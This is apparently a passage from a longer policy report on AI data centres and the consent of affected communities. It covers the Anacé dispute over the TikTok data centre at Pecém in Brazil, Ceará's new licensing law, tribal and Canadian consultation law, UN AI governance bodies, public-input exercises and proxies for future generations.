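Brazil's largest data centre is under construction in the Pecém port and industrial complex, in the north-eastern state of Ceará. Omnia, part of the investment group Pátria, is developing it with the wind and solar firm Casa dos Ventos. They plan to invest about 200 billion reais (very roughly $40 billion) by 2035 on a site of about 70 hectares, according to CNN Brasil's *MPF e DPU pedem paralisação de mega data center do TikTok* (2026). ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, has contracted all of the initial 200 megawatts.

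In *Contribuição sobre tecnologias relacionadas às mudanças climáticas*, the consumer organisation Idec puts the expected electricity demand at 5,040 megawatt-hours a day and equates this with the use of 2.2 million people. The comparison is correct only for household use, about 2.3 kilowatt-hours per person a day. The daily figure is equivalent to a constant 210 megawatts, or about 1.8 terawatt-hours a year.

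The Anacé traditionally occupy areas in Caucaia, where the data centre is being built, and in neighbouring São Gonçalo do Amarante (Levi, 2026, *Povo Anacé denuncia violações de direitos com instalação de data center*). The site is two kilometres from the protected Cauípe lagoon, and the Cauípe river runs through Anacé territory, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Some Anacé families already live in the Taba dos Anacé reserve because the state resettled them to make room for the Pecém industrial complex.

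Water is the main worry, and the plans for it seem to have changed. In August 2026, Rárisson Sampaio of Inesc, a Brazilian policy institute, described the changes in Ceará to a Senate committee (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas* [official transcript], 2026). He said a closed cooling system was discussed first, then reused water, but the application for water rights was for new wells, which would compete with the supply of nearby towns. Sampaio is a critic of the industry, and engineers can have good reasons to revise a design. But if a people had consented to the closed system, that consent would not cover the wells.

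Brazil normally licenses a large project in three stages. A preliminary licence approves the location and concept, an installation licence allows construction, and an operating licence allows the project to start running. Consultation should take place before the preliminary licence is granted, while the state can still choose another site. Semace, Ceará's environmental agency, approved the project on the basis of a simplified study instead of a full environmental impact assessment (EIA).

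In late August 2025, the Anacé filed a formal complaint asking for the licensing to be suspended, as reported in Rest of World's *Indigenous group in Brazil takes TikTok to court over planned data center* (2025). Their leaders said that officials had violated their right to consultation and dismissed their concerns about water. Federal prosecutors also questioned the state's authorisation that year, but construction began in January 2026.

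### The mission and the new law

In July 2026 the National Human Rights Council (CNDH) sent a mission to Ceará. The federal government and civil society hold equal numbers of seats on the council, which examines complaints and issues recommendations, according to its report on an earlier mining inquiry, *Relatório da Missão sobre as violações decorrentes das atividades de grandes empreendimentos* (2026). The mission's programme included visits to the affected areas and public hearings (Cavalcanti, *Missão do CNDH apura ameaças e impactos de data centers sobre territórios*, 2026). By 10 July it had listened to Anacé communities in Pirapora, Cauípe and Taba dos Anacé (photographs in Brasil de Fato, *Missão do Conselho Nacional dos Direitos Humanos investiga impactos socioambientais e territoriais*, 2026). The council neither grants nor refuses licences, and it heard the Anacé six months after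 construction had started.

That same week, on 8 July, the governor sent the state assembly a bill on licensing data centres and large batteries. The deputies passed it on 14 July by 22 votes to 6, with one abstention, while environmental activists in the gallery shouted "shame". Some of the governor's allies voted against it. Guilherme Sampaio, the government's leader in the assembly, played down their dissent by saying that certain deputies had not had enough time or opportunity to inform themselves (Diário do Nordeste, *Alece aprova novas regras ambientais para data centers*, 2026). If six days were too short for elected deputies with staff, they were certainly too short for the Anacé. The written committee opinions in the bill's file are dated 27 July to 3 August, after the vote, perhaps because committees can first give their opinions on urgent bills orally.

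The text itself, the Assembleia Legislativa do Ceará's *Autógrafo de Lei número duzentos e vinte e seis*, classifies data centres by power:

| Capacity | Who licenses it | Study required |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 MW | Normally the municipality | Set by the municipality, or a basic control plan and report if the state steps in |
| Over 20 and up to 100 MW | The state, in two stages | Simplified environmental study |
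| Over 100 MW | The state, in three stages | Simplified environmental report |

The deputies rated the polluting potential of data centres as "high", but the rules do not require a full EIA for a data centre of any size. Large battery parks, which they rated "medium", need the same simplified report as a 500-megawatt data centre. The law also lets the state offer tax relief to data centres and battery parks, and public land to battery parks. It does not mention consulting Indigenous peoples.

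The governor argued that the bill was needed to set objective criteria, which would give developers legal certainty and make the agencies more efficient, according to the Assembleia Legislativa do Ceará's *Projeto de Lei oriundo da Mensagem n.º 9.560/2026* (2026). Clear thresholds are an improvement on deciding each case by negotiation. Semace will also set the minimum content of the reports, so it could require a chapter about Indigenous communities. A state law cannot cancel the duty to consult, because Brazil's Supreme Court ranks human-rights treaties above ordinary legislation. But a developer who reads only the state's rules will find no step at which to approach the Anacé, which makes a repeat of Pecém more likely. Levi reports that another project has already been announced for Caucaia.

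Convention 169 arguably required the state to consult the Anacé about the bill too, since the convention covers laws as well as permits. The state could reply that a general licensing law affects nobody directly until an agency applies it, but that argument is weak when the country's largest data centre is already under construction beside the Anacé.

### The lawsuit over Pecém

On 10 September 2026 the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office and the Federal Public Defender's Office announced a suit against Omnia and Semace. They want the court to bar the data centre from operating until officials have consulted the Anacé and the project has had a full EIA. They also ask the court to stop Semace from issuing the operating licence, as an urgent measure. The suit seeks monitoring of the project's noise and its effects on water, electricity and other nearby communities, which would give non-Indigenous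 neighbours some protection as well. Diário do Nordeste's *MPF e DPU protocolam na Justiça ação contra data center do TikTok* (2026) reported on 14 September that the state of Ceará and the municipality of Caucaia became defendants too after an initial court order. Semace said it had not yet received formal notice.

Omnia does not expect the case to delay the opening, planned for July 2027. Its director in Ceará, Wellyson Costa, called the demands "additional requests, only for the operating phase" and promised to provide every clarification needed. *Omnia segue cronograma de Data Center do TikTok no Ceará* (Diário do Nordeste, 2026) reports that by then the structure of the first of two main buildings was complete and work on the second was about to start. *Entidades pedem paralisação imediata das obras do data center do TikTok* (Fischer, 2026) reports that four civil-society organisations,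 including Idec, asked for an immediate halt to construction. No ruling on the prosecutors' urgent request had been found by early December, though one may exist.

Costa's description of the suit is correct, and it shows why the suit is a limited remedy. Even if the prosecutors win on every point, the Anacé will be discussing a data centre that has already been built. They could still influence the wells, the generators, the noise and any compensation, but not the choice of site. They would have some leverage, because leaving such an expensive building idle would cost its owners a great deal each month. But a judge who allows construction to continue also makes a later refusal harder to respect, because officials will weigh it against the billions of reais already invested.

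Meeting one of the suit's two demands would not meet the other. A full EIA can still overlook the Anacé. In an earlier case over a gas-fired power plant in the same complex, two Anacé organisations and an environmental institute alleged that the EIA had overlooked nearby Indigenous communities, according to the Brazilian Climate Litigation Platform. If the Anacé were consulted without an EIA, they would be answering without reliable information on what they stand to lose.

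### When members of a people disagree

The data centre has also divided the Anacé. Their leader Roberto Anacé, who opposes the project, told Mongabay that it had separated relatives, "causing fights, personal interests, bringing out ambition and hatred in human beings". Relatives on the other side would presumably describe the quarrels differently, and some of them are likely to want the construction work.

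A people can consent to a project even if some of its members disagree. Nobody expects the voters of an Ohio county to be unanimous, and a people that needed unanimity could hardly ever consent to anything. The people's own rules determine how large a majority or how broad a consensus is enough. Outsiders should not choose the faction they prefer, as a government does when it deals only with the leaders who favour a project, or as a foreign campaign group does when it treats only the opponents as authentic.

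Developers can make the divisions worse by offering jobs or payments to individual families before the people as a whole has decided. A family that accepts has a private reason to support the project at the assembly. It would be better for developers to take all offers to the collective institution first and make them public. Members may still quarrel, but they will be arguing over the same offer.

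### Bans, moratoria and ownership in North America

Tribal governments in the United States, unlike the Anacé, can pass their own land-use laws for their reservations, so a developer who wants to build there needs the tribe's agreement however international law defines consent. The Northern Cheyenne, in Montana, have banned data centres. Mongabay reports that the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians and the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians have passed moratoria on them.

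A moratorium suits a tribe that is still undecided. It stops developers from signing up landowners one by one while the tribe studies water and power, and the tribe can still grant permission afterward. A ban protects the land more firmly but may deter a better offer later, although the council that passed the ban can usually repeal it.

Neither has much effect beyond the reservation boundary. A data centre on private land next door can draw on the same river, as in the Rappahannock Tribe's dispute in Virginia, and raise the same electricity bills. Meta is building a data centre costing more than $1 billion in east Tulsa, Oklahoma, in a region with many tribal citizens. Some people there support it. Cheyenna Morgan, an enrolled member of the Keetoowah Band who helps coordinate the coalition Stop Data Colonialism, told Mongabay that local power bills had already risen and that she expected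 them to rise further. Her account alone does not show that the data centre caused the increase. In March, Tulsa's city council paused data-centre construction to study the effects, a decision the tribes could influence only as neighbours and voters.

Some Indigenous nations want data centres. The Woodland Cree First Nation, in the Canadian province of Alberta, has announced a 650-megawatt data centre that will run on electricity from a power plant that is now idle, and it will hold 51 per cent of the project. Like other governments, it cites mainly income and jobs, and it has as much right as they do to act on those reasons. Respecting a people's right to decide means accepting its consent as well as its refusal.

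Unlike consultation, part-ownership lets a nation see the accounts, share the profits and influence the design for as long as the data centre runs. How much control a 51 per cent share brings depends on the contract, because a minority investor may keep a veto over budgets or borrowing. A nation that borrows to buy its share carries part of the risk. Its government also has a conflict of interest, since it earns money from a project whose noise and water use it should be monitoring. A separate environmental body that answers to the nation's members, not the company's board, would reduce that conflict.

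An Indigenous nation can approve the use of its own land, but it cannot consent for other peoples affected by a project. If the Woodland Cree plant burned gas and ran at 80 per cent of its capacity, it would emit about 1.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, assuming the usual 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The resulting warming would also affect peoples who had not approved the plant.

### Wonder Valley and the duty to consult

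In December 2024 the investor Kevin O'Leary announced Wonder Valley, a data centre project in northern Alberta that would eventually have 7.5 gigawatts of power, 25 times as much as the first phase at Boyce, and cost about 70 billion Canadian dollars. The following month Chief Sheldon Sunshine of the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation wrote an open letter to Alberta's premier, objecting that nobody had consulted the nation and that the project threatened its water and treaty rights. Those rights come from Treaty 8 of 1899, which also covers the Woodland Cree. The treaty allows members to hunt, fish and trap across a wide area beyond their reserves.

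In Canadian law the Crown, meaning the federal or provincial government, has a duty to consult Indigenous peoples when it considers a decision that might harm rights of theirs that it knows or should know about. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Haida* (2004). How much the Crown must do depends on the strength of the right and the seriousness of the harm. At the lower end it must give notice, share information and discuss the response. At the upper end it may have to change the project. The court said that this process does not give Indigenous peoples a veto. But ten years later it held that where a nation has proven title to land, the government needs either the nation's consent or a strong justification for going ahead without it.

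The duty to consult rests on the Crown, not the company, which helps to explain how a nation can learn of a large project only after the public announcement. An investor's press conference does not trigger the duty, and a municipality's sale of industrial land generally does not either, because Canadian courts have not treated municipalities as the Crown. The duty clearly applies once the province considers a water licence or approves a power plant, but by then the developer has chosen the site. The Supreme Court said in 2010 that high-level strategic decisions can also trigger the duty. Sturgeon Lake could therefore argue that Alberta should have consulted it when the province began trying to attract the project, though a general effort to attract investment is harder to challenge than a specific permit.

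A public meeting does not fulfil the duty to consult. In 2005 the Supreme Court considered a winter road planned near the reserve of the Mikisew Cree, another Treaty 8 nation. Federal officials had sent the nation the same information as the general public and invited it to open houses. The court held that they should have engaged the nation directly about its hunting and trapping, even though the road was a fairly minor project. A data-centre complex of several gigawatts would require considerably more consultation.

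Courts can also use Treaty 8 to address harm that builds up across many projects. In 2021 a judge in British Columbia found that the province had broken the treaty by permitting so much industry that the Blueberry River First Nations could no longer meaningfully use their land. The loss came from the combined effect of many projects, including wells and roads, rather than from any single one. Assessing data centres one at a time would miss the same kind of loss, so a nation facing several proposals should ask for a limit on the total.

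Canadian law is weaker than Convention 169 on legislation. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that the duty to consult does not apply to making laws. Under that rule, Ceará's six-day licensing bill would not have breached the duty to consult.

### What Indigenous delegates asked for at the UN

Indigenous leaders discussed data centres in July 2026 at a session of the Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a group of independent experts who advise the UN Human Rights Council. The Expert Mechanism can study a problem and recommend action, but it cannot stop a project. According to Mongabay, participants called for data centres to comply with free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), and for Indigenous peoples to take part in developing, running and governing the AI systems that affect them. Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway said that large data centres were already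 putting pressure on Sámi territory and that "we need to be at the table".

The delegates disagreed about data centres. Rochelle Diver, the UN environmental treaties coordinator for the International Indian Treaty Council, called for support for a moratorium on them. Others saw benefits if developers obtained consent. Matthew Rantanen, an advocate for internet access in Native communities, wanted renewable power, other ways of cooling and detailed studies before any permit was issued. A moratorium would give peoples without lawyers time to prepare. It would also stop the Woodland Cree from building their chosen project, unless it made an exception for projects that Indigenous nations own or approve.

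Delegates gave equal importance to consent over knowledge, and wanted rules to stop AI developers from collecting Indigenous knowledge without permission. The procedure for land is hard to apply to knowledge, because a story or a plant remedy may belong to several peoples, and because a text is difficult to remove from a model that has learned from it. The Māori have gone furthest in building institutions for this. Te Kāhui Raraunga has produced frameworks for governing data and AI, and leaders from 85 tribal nations meet every quarter to check that the work follows their priorities.

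FPIC was least useful to Julia Aka Wille, an Inuk from Greenland who spoke at the invitation of the Inuit Circumpolar Council. Greenland has no data centres, so no developer needs Inuit permission to build one there. The ice is melting, partly because of emissions from other countries, and Wille said that her people could no longer live as they used to. The Declaration's rule on projects "affecting their lands" might cover this harm if read broadly, but no government asks the Inuit before it approves a gas plant in Louisiana. Like the farmer in Mozambique, she has a stronger claim to a say over total emissions than over any single permit. Wille also hoped that AI could help to teach and preserve her language.

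## Giving Global South countries a part in international AI decisions

If the farmer in Mozambique gets any say in how much AI companies build, it will probably be through Mozambique's government, in talks with other governments and the companies. Far more countries take part in such talks than did two years ago. But the talks are mostly about whether AI models are safe, and they hardly cover how many data centres the world should have.

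### From seven initiatives to 163 delegations

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a temporary group of experts advising the UN Secretary-General, examined seven prominent international initiatives on AI outside the UN, such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. It found that seven countries belonged to all seven initiatives, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. Only G7 members could belong to all seven, because one of the initiatives was a statement by ministers of the G7, a club of seven rich democracies. Most of the 118 had not refused to join, since several of the initiatives were open only to members of a club or invited guests.

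The group proposed two permanent bodies, and the UN General Assembly created both by consensus in August 2025. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to every country, as well as to companies, researchers and campaigners. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes an annual report for the Dialogue.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). He must have meant a narrower kind of discussion, because nearly every country belongs to UNESCO, whose members adopted a recommendation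 on AI ethics in 2021. Still, most of the delegations were apparently new to this kind of negotiation.

The Dialogue can't make rules. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary of what they saw as emerging agreement. One point was that gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

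Whoever writes such a summary has a good deal of power. If each of the 163 delegations had spoken for three minutes, the speeches alone would have taken about eight hours of a two-day meeting. A speaker in the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counted more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that it remains unclear how far anyone will act on them.

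### Who sits on the scientific panel

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years. Anyone could apply, and over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries did. The Secretary-General chose the 40 for their expertise, also considering geography, gender and nominations from governments, according to the UN's *FAQ*. No more than two members may share a nationality. The General Assembly then approved the whole list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*).

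Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, asked that these countries be fairly included in shaping AI governance and regretted that anyone had called a vote.

Sorting the nationalities in the UN's *Panel Members* by the UN's regional groups gives this distribution:

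| Regional group | Panel members | Countries in the group | Rough share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 54 | 19% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 54 | 57% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 33 | 8% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 23 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others, including the US, Canada and Australia | 15 | 29 | 12% |

Africa's share of the seats is about equal to its share of the world's population, which is rare in an international body on technology. The Western group has three times as many seats as it would have in proportion to its population, and Asia-Pacific has less than half. Part of Asia's shortfall is due to the limit of two seats per nationality, since China and India have more than a third of the world's people but can hold at most four seats together.

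Four of the panel's eight African members work at universities outside Africa, in Luxembourg, Switzerland, Canada and the United States, and a fifth runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. This is partly because African universities have less money and fewer computers. A scientist who moved from Senegal to Princeton may still know Senegal far better than American colleagues do, but is less likely to experience its power cuts than one who stayed. The panel also includes employees of Google DeepMind and Meta, who must disclose conflicts of interest. None of the 40 members' short biographies mentions work with Indigenous peoples or with communities near data centres.

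The members serve as individuals, so the eight Africans don't represent Africa and no African government can instruct them. This is sensible for a scientific body, but their presence doesn't give people in their home countries a say. The panel also cannot set rules or recommend particular policies. It can choose topics for shorter briefs, and the UN does not review or approve its findings, so it could publish an assessment of who is harmed by AI's use of electricity, water and minerals without any government's permission. Such an assessment may be the most useful thing the panel could do for the people in this report who lack reliable figures.

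### The Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit

Two meetings in November 2026 took opposite approaches to membership. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 government leaders, company executives and researchers, most by video. Six countries and ten companies signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The six countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). None of them is in Africa or Latin America, and Bahrain, the only one in Asia, is a wealthy Gulf state.

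By the next day, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had also signed, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Two weeks later, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed at the time of Stanciuc's report on the launch, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

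The signatories promise to work on common methods for testing advanced models, to share warnings about serious incidents and to make sure that developers can shut their models down. Sierra Leone can join these promises but did not help to shape them as an original signatory. The text contains nothing on electricity, water, land or minerals. The closest it comes is a line in which policymakers recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". The signatories were evidently thinking of accidents and attacks, though a lawyer could argue that the line also covers climate damage.

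On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres called on all UN members to negotiate a common framework for managing AI risks, to be ready within a year and backed by independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). It would cover testing, safeguards, transparency and help for countries that cannot afford to apply the rules. At the General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI in 2026, compared with three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

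A year is very short for an agreement among 193 countries, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The United States already objects to the UN's much weaker panel. A small group can move faster, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which run large AI systems, have at least signed the Paris Call. Defenders of such groups usually say that others can join later. This works for technical standards on which everyone's interests are similar, but it works badly where the latecomers' interests differ from the founders', because the founders have already chosen the subject.

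One compromise is to bring a few more countries into the small group. France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt throughout the G7's AI discussions in 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. But the host chooses which countries to invite, and those invited are among the largest and best staffed in their regions. They also have no mandate to speak for other countries, as Kenya would need in order to represent Mozambique.

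### What a seat is worth

A country with a seat in AI negotiations can still lack influence. A small state may have a handful of diplomats in Geneva who cover trade, health, refugees and AI together, while a large AI company can send specialists who work on nothing else. If a government sends two officials to four AI meetings a year at $5,000 per person per trip, the travel costs $40,000, which a donor could easily pay. It is harder to find two officials who can tell whether a proposed safety test is any good, and to keep them when a company offers several times their salary.

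The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, said in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that commitments need financing and measurable progress. Aneja and Gupta propose regular regional meetings with the money and authority to shape the Dialogue's agenda, and a formal process for including evidence from affected communities in its findings. Regional meetings would cut travel costs and bring together countries that share a river or a power grid, and so have similar reasons to care where data centres go.

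Computing capacity is much more unequally distributed than seats in international AI bodies. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* that the United States used 45 per cent of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024, China 25 per cent, Europe 15 per cent and all other countries combined 15 per cent. Data centres used about 540 kilowatt-hours a year per person in the United States and less than one in Africa.

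Those figures include ordinary computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers AI alone, with data on about 500 large machines. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of their combined performance and China 15 per cent. The data cover only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, and the exact shares will have changed because companies have built a great deal since.

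Host countries also have less control over data centres than the centres' locations suggest. *The New York Times* reported in June 2025, drawing on Oxford University research, that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work.

Ownership gives a government more to bargain with in a negotiation. A government with AI data centres on its territory can inspect them, tax them or refuse them power. Its researchers can test a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's report, and its talented engineers have less reason to leave. Guterres argued in Bridgetown that power is moving from states "to a small number of companies and persons". Most governments have little to bargain with when they meet those companies.

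Countries without computing capacity can still have some influence. In climate negotiations, small island states with almost no emissions formed an alliance and helped get the 1.5-degree goal into the 2015 Paris Agreement. They had little economic weight, but they agreed on one demand and repeated it for years. The example is only partly encouraging, because large emitters accepted the goal but kept emitting.

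Governments can also set conditions as customers. In Bridgetown someone asked Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said yes, and that it "has to be a condition of the sale". Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could decline to sell there. Caribbean countries or African Union members buying together would be harder to refuse. A joint buyer could also ask where the computers are and what powers them. The switch itself would be less useful, since it would stop Barbadians from using a model but not someone abroad from using it against a Barbadian bank.

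Participants at the summit proposed that regions share pools of AI chips. A pool of 1,000 chips would cost very roughly $40 million, including the servers. The 300-megawatt data centre imagined earlier would hold about 140,000. The pool would be too small to train a model that rivals the largest companies' systems, but universities could use it to test how well existing models work in local languages. The UN panel's November brief recommends such tests because models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles.

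### Asking the public directly

Some companies and nonprofits have bypassed governments and asked ordinary people what they want from AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the national population, cast 38,252 votes on proposed rules for a chatbot's behaviour and submitted 1,127 of their own. Anthropic turned the widely supported proposals into a set of principles and trained a test model on them.

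The public's principles overlapped by roughly half with the ones Anthropic had written. The resulting model showed less social bias in tests and did about as well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, on disability rights, to the rules for Claude. But every participant lived in the United States, and all the questions were about how a chatbot should behave.

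Meta's Community Forum, held the same year with Stanford University, had a somewhat wider geographic reach. It brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read background material, talked in small groups and questioned experts before giving their views, so their answers were better informed than those from a quick poll. They too discussed how chatbots should behave.

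The Collective Intelligence Project has since run Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys unconnected with the UN meeting of almost the same name. A typical round has about 1,000 participants in dozens of countries, who answer fixed questions, write comments and rate one another's comments. The topics have mainly been trust in AI, emotional attachment to chatbots, and hopes and fears for the future. The series reaches many more countries than the company exercises, but with few participants in each. If 1,000 people come from 60 countries, the average is about 17 per country, too few to show what Kenyans or Peruvians think. Recruiting online also misses people without internet access, who gain least from AI but may live near a mine.

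These exercises are worthwhile and can improve products. But they have barely begun to include people in decisions to build AI, because their organisers asked how AI should behave, not whether or where to build it. A company that asks people for rules for its chatbot has already set its computing budget. Adding questions about building would not be hard. An organiser could tell people in Santiago how much water and electricity two data centre designs would use and what jobs and services the city would get, then ask which design they preferred, if either. The company would need to promise in advance to publish the answers and explain its decision, so that the exercise was more than market research.

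### Where people are hopeful about AI

Surveys suggest that giving the Global South more say might lead to fewer restraints on AI companies, although campaigners for it often expect more. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, published in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83 per cent of people in China, 80 per cent in Indonesia and 77 per cent in Thailand thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. The share was 40 per cent in Canada, 39 per cent in the United States and 36 per cent in the Netherlands.

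In a larger study, the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies, 57 per cent of people were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39 per cent in advanced economies.

The pattern has exceptions. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, published in October 2025, about half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, a similar share to that in the United States. In South Korea, a rich country, only 16 per cent were. Pew also found that 14 per cent of Indians and 12 per cent of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI, compared with roughly half of Americans, Germans and Japanese. Some of the optimism in poorer countries may fade as people there learn more about AI. Ipsos's online samples in these countries also tend to be more urban and educated than the population as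 a whole.

None of these questions was about living beside a data centre. Someone in Cerrillos can use a chatbot every day and still vote against drilling wells for a data centre. A government therefore can't infer much from national enthusiasm about whether a particular community will accept a project.

At the international level, though, Global South governments have mostly asked for more AI. China wanted the scientific panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and the Bridgetown summit ended with a call for more investment in the Global South's AI capacity. Aneja and Gupta object that such talks assume more access to AI is good in itself and neglect who profits. In APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, two coalitions of civil-society groups asked the UN Dialogue for an approach led by the Global South that respects planetary boundaries and justice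 between generations. Governments and campaigners from the same countries are asking for different things. The governments have the better claim to speak for voters where elections are free, but the campaigners are more likely to have talked to people near the sites.

Anyone who supports inclusion because of the all-affected principle has to accept that the people included may choose growth. They would have good grounds, since rich countries built their data centres first and would be inconsistent to urge restraint just as Africans ask for their own. The environmental consequences could still be large. If data centres worldwide had used as much electricity per person as those in the United States did in 2024, they would have used about 4,400 terawatt-hours that year, more than ten times the actual total.

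Sharing computing more fairly need not raise total emissions if rich countries build less, or if the new data centres run on clean power. Governments could agree on a limit for emissions from computing and divide it partly by population, as some economists have long proposed for emissions in general. Mozambique could then use its share or sell it. Neither the Paris Call nor the aims Guterres listed in Bridgetown include such a limit, and the countries with most of the computers would have to give up the most under one.

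## Choosing someone to speak for future generations

People who will be born in 2080 cannot choose a representative, whereas the government of Mozambique can send a diplomat to Geneva to argue for its farmers. If someone speaks for future people when a company or a government decides what AI to build, people alive today will have picked that person. Wales, Hungary, Israel and Finland have set up official bodies to look after future generations, and researchers in Japan have asked ordinary people to argue as if they lived several decades from now.

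### A proxy whom future people cannot choose or dismiss

Voters authorise a politician to speak for them in one election and hold the politician to account in the next. Future people can do neither. The nearest parallel is a small child's court-appointed guardian, but a judge can replace that guardian, and the child may one day complain. By the time someone born in 2080 is old enough to object to what a proxy said in 2026, the proxy will almost certainly be dead.

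The proxy may also be wrong about what future people want, and future people will not all want the same thing. Someone born in 2040 may benefit from drugs that AI helped to discover and live through only part of the warming, while someone born in 2200 may take those drugs for granted and still live with the warming. A proxy with strong opinions about AI could attribute them to either person, since neither exists yet to disagree.

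Living people must also decide how much power to give the proxy. Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, points out that treating future people like present citizens raises awkward practical questions, starting with their numbers. If future people had seats in proportion to their numbers, they would have a permanent majority, because over enough centuries they will far outnumber the living. Any smaller share would be a concession from the living, who would set its terms.

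The argument for having a proxy anyway is that future generations have no political power without one. Tremmel (2021), in *The Four-Branches Model of Government*, quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas: "The nonexistent has no lobby, and the unborn are powerless." According to *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025), democracies provide better for future generations than autocracies do in forest preservation, public finances and early childhood education, but they still have a built-in bias toward the short term. This is a reason to supplement elections rather than replace them.

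Whatever people in 2200 believe or enjoy, they will need drinkable water and a climate in which crops grow, so a proxy does not have to guess everything. Doubts about a proxy's authority are weaker when the proxy defends such basic needs than when the proxy claims to know what kind of society future people would like.

### Representing future people or only considering them

In a 2016 essay, *Can We Represent Future Generations?*, the philosopher Anja Karnein proposes a kind of representative for future people, which she calls a surrogate. Surrogates are living people who can press claims that future people cannot. They can challenge officials who ignore those claims and so hold them accountable.

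This leaves open who the surrogate should be. In *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, Byskov and Hyams (2022) suggest choosing someone whom future people could reasonably be expected to accept. That person should know from experience what future people's lives may be like and want to act on their behalf. They conclude that communities already suffering from climate change fit best. By this test, the farmer in Mozambique would be a better proxy for the people of 2100 than a retired judge in London.

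Their proposal would give a voice to two excluded groups at once, and a farmers' association could at least dismiss a spokesperson who did badly. But the farmer has his own interests. He may want cheap electricity from a new gas plant this decade, and it would be unfair to expect him to argue against the plant for people who do not exist yet. Young people, another popular choice, have the same conflict, and the evidence is mixed on whether they favour the long term more than their parents do.

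Other philosophers think the living should take future people into account without pretending to represent them. Jensen (2017), in *Future Generations in Democracy*, argues that supporters of representation overlook the harm it does to political equality, open debate and citizens' autonomy. Suppose a parliament reserves ten of its hundred seats for future generations. Whoever chooses those ten members has more influence than other citizens. In debates, the ten can claim that posterity agrees with them, which nobody can check. If they block a law that most elected members support, living citizens lose some of their power to govern themselves.

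The political theorist Ludvig Beckman follows the all-subjected principle in giving a say only to those whom the law binds. He argues that democracy does not require a voice for the unborn, because they will be able to repeal our laws. His argument is weaker for the lasting physical effects of those laws. A parliament in 2080 could repeal an AI law from 2026, but that would not remove the carbon dioxide emitted by the gas plants the law had encouraged.

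Jensen's objections are serious if a proxy can vote or veto, but much weaker if the proxy can only demand information, publish an opinion and make officials answer it, because elected politicians still decide. Future people may have no right to such a proxy, since those in the far future are not yet particular people (the non-identity problem), but living people can still have good reason to appoint one.

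### What the Welsh commissioner can and cannot do

Wales has the best-known proxy of this kind. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* created a Future Generations Commissioner, whose general duty includes acting as "a guardian of the ability of future generations to meet their needs". Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner after consulting a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Derek Walker has held the post since 2023 and will serve until 2030.

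The Act gives most of its duties to public bodies. They must set objectives that contribute to seven goals for Wales and take reasonable steps to meet those objectives. In doing so, they must consider the long term, try to prevent problems, involve the public, work with others and consider how their objectives affect one another. These duties apply to 55 public bodies, including the Welsh government and local councils, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). They do not apply to a private company that builds a data centre.

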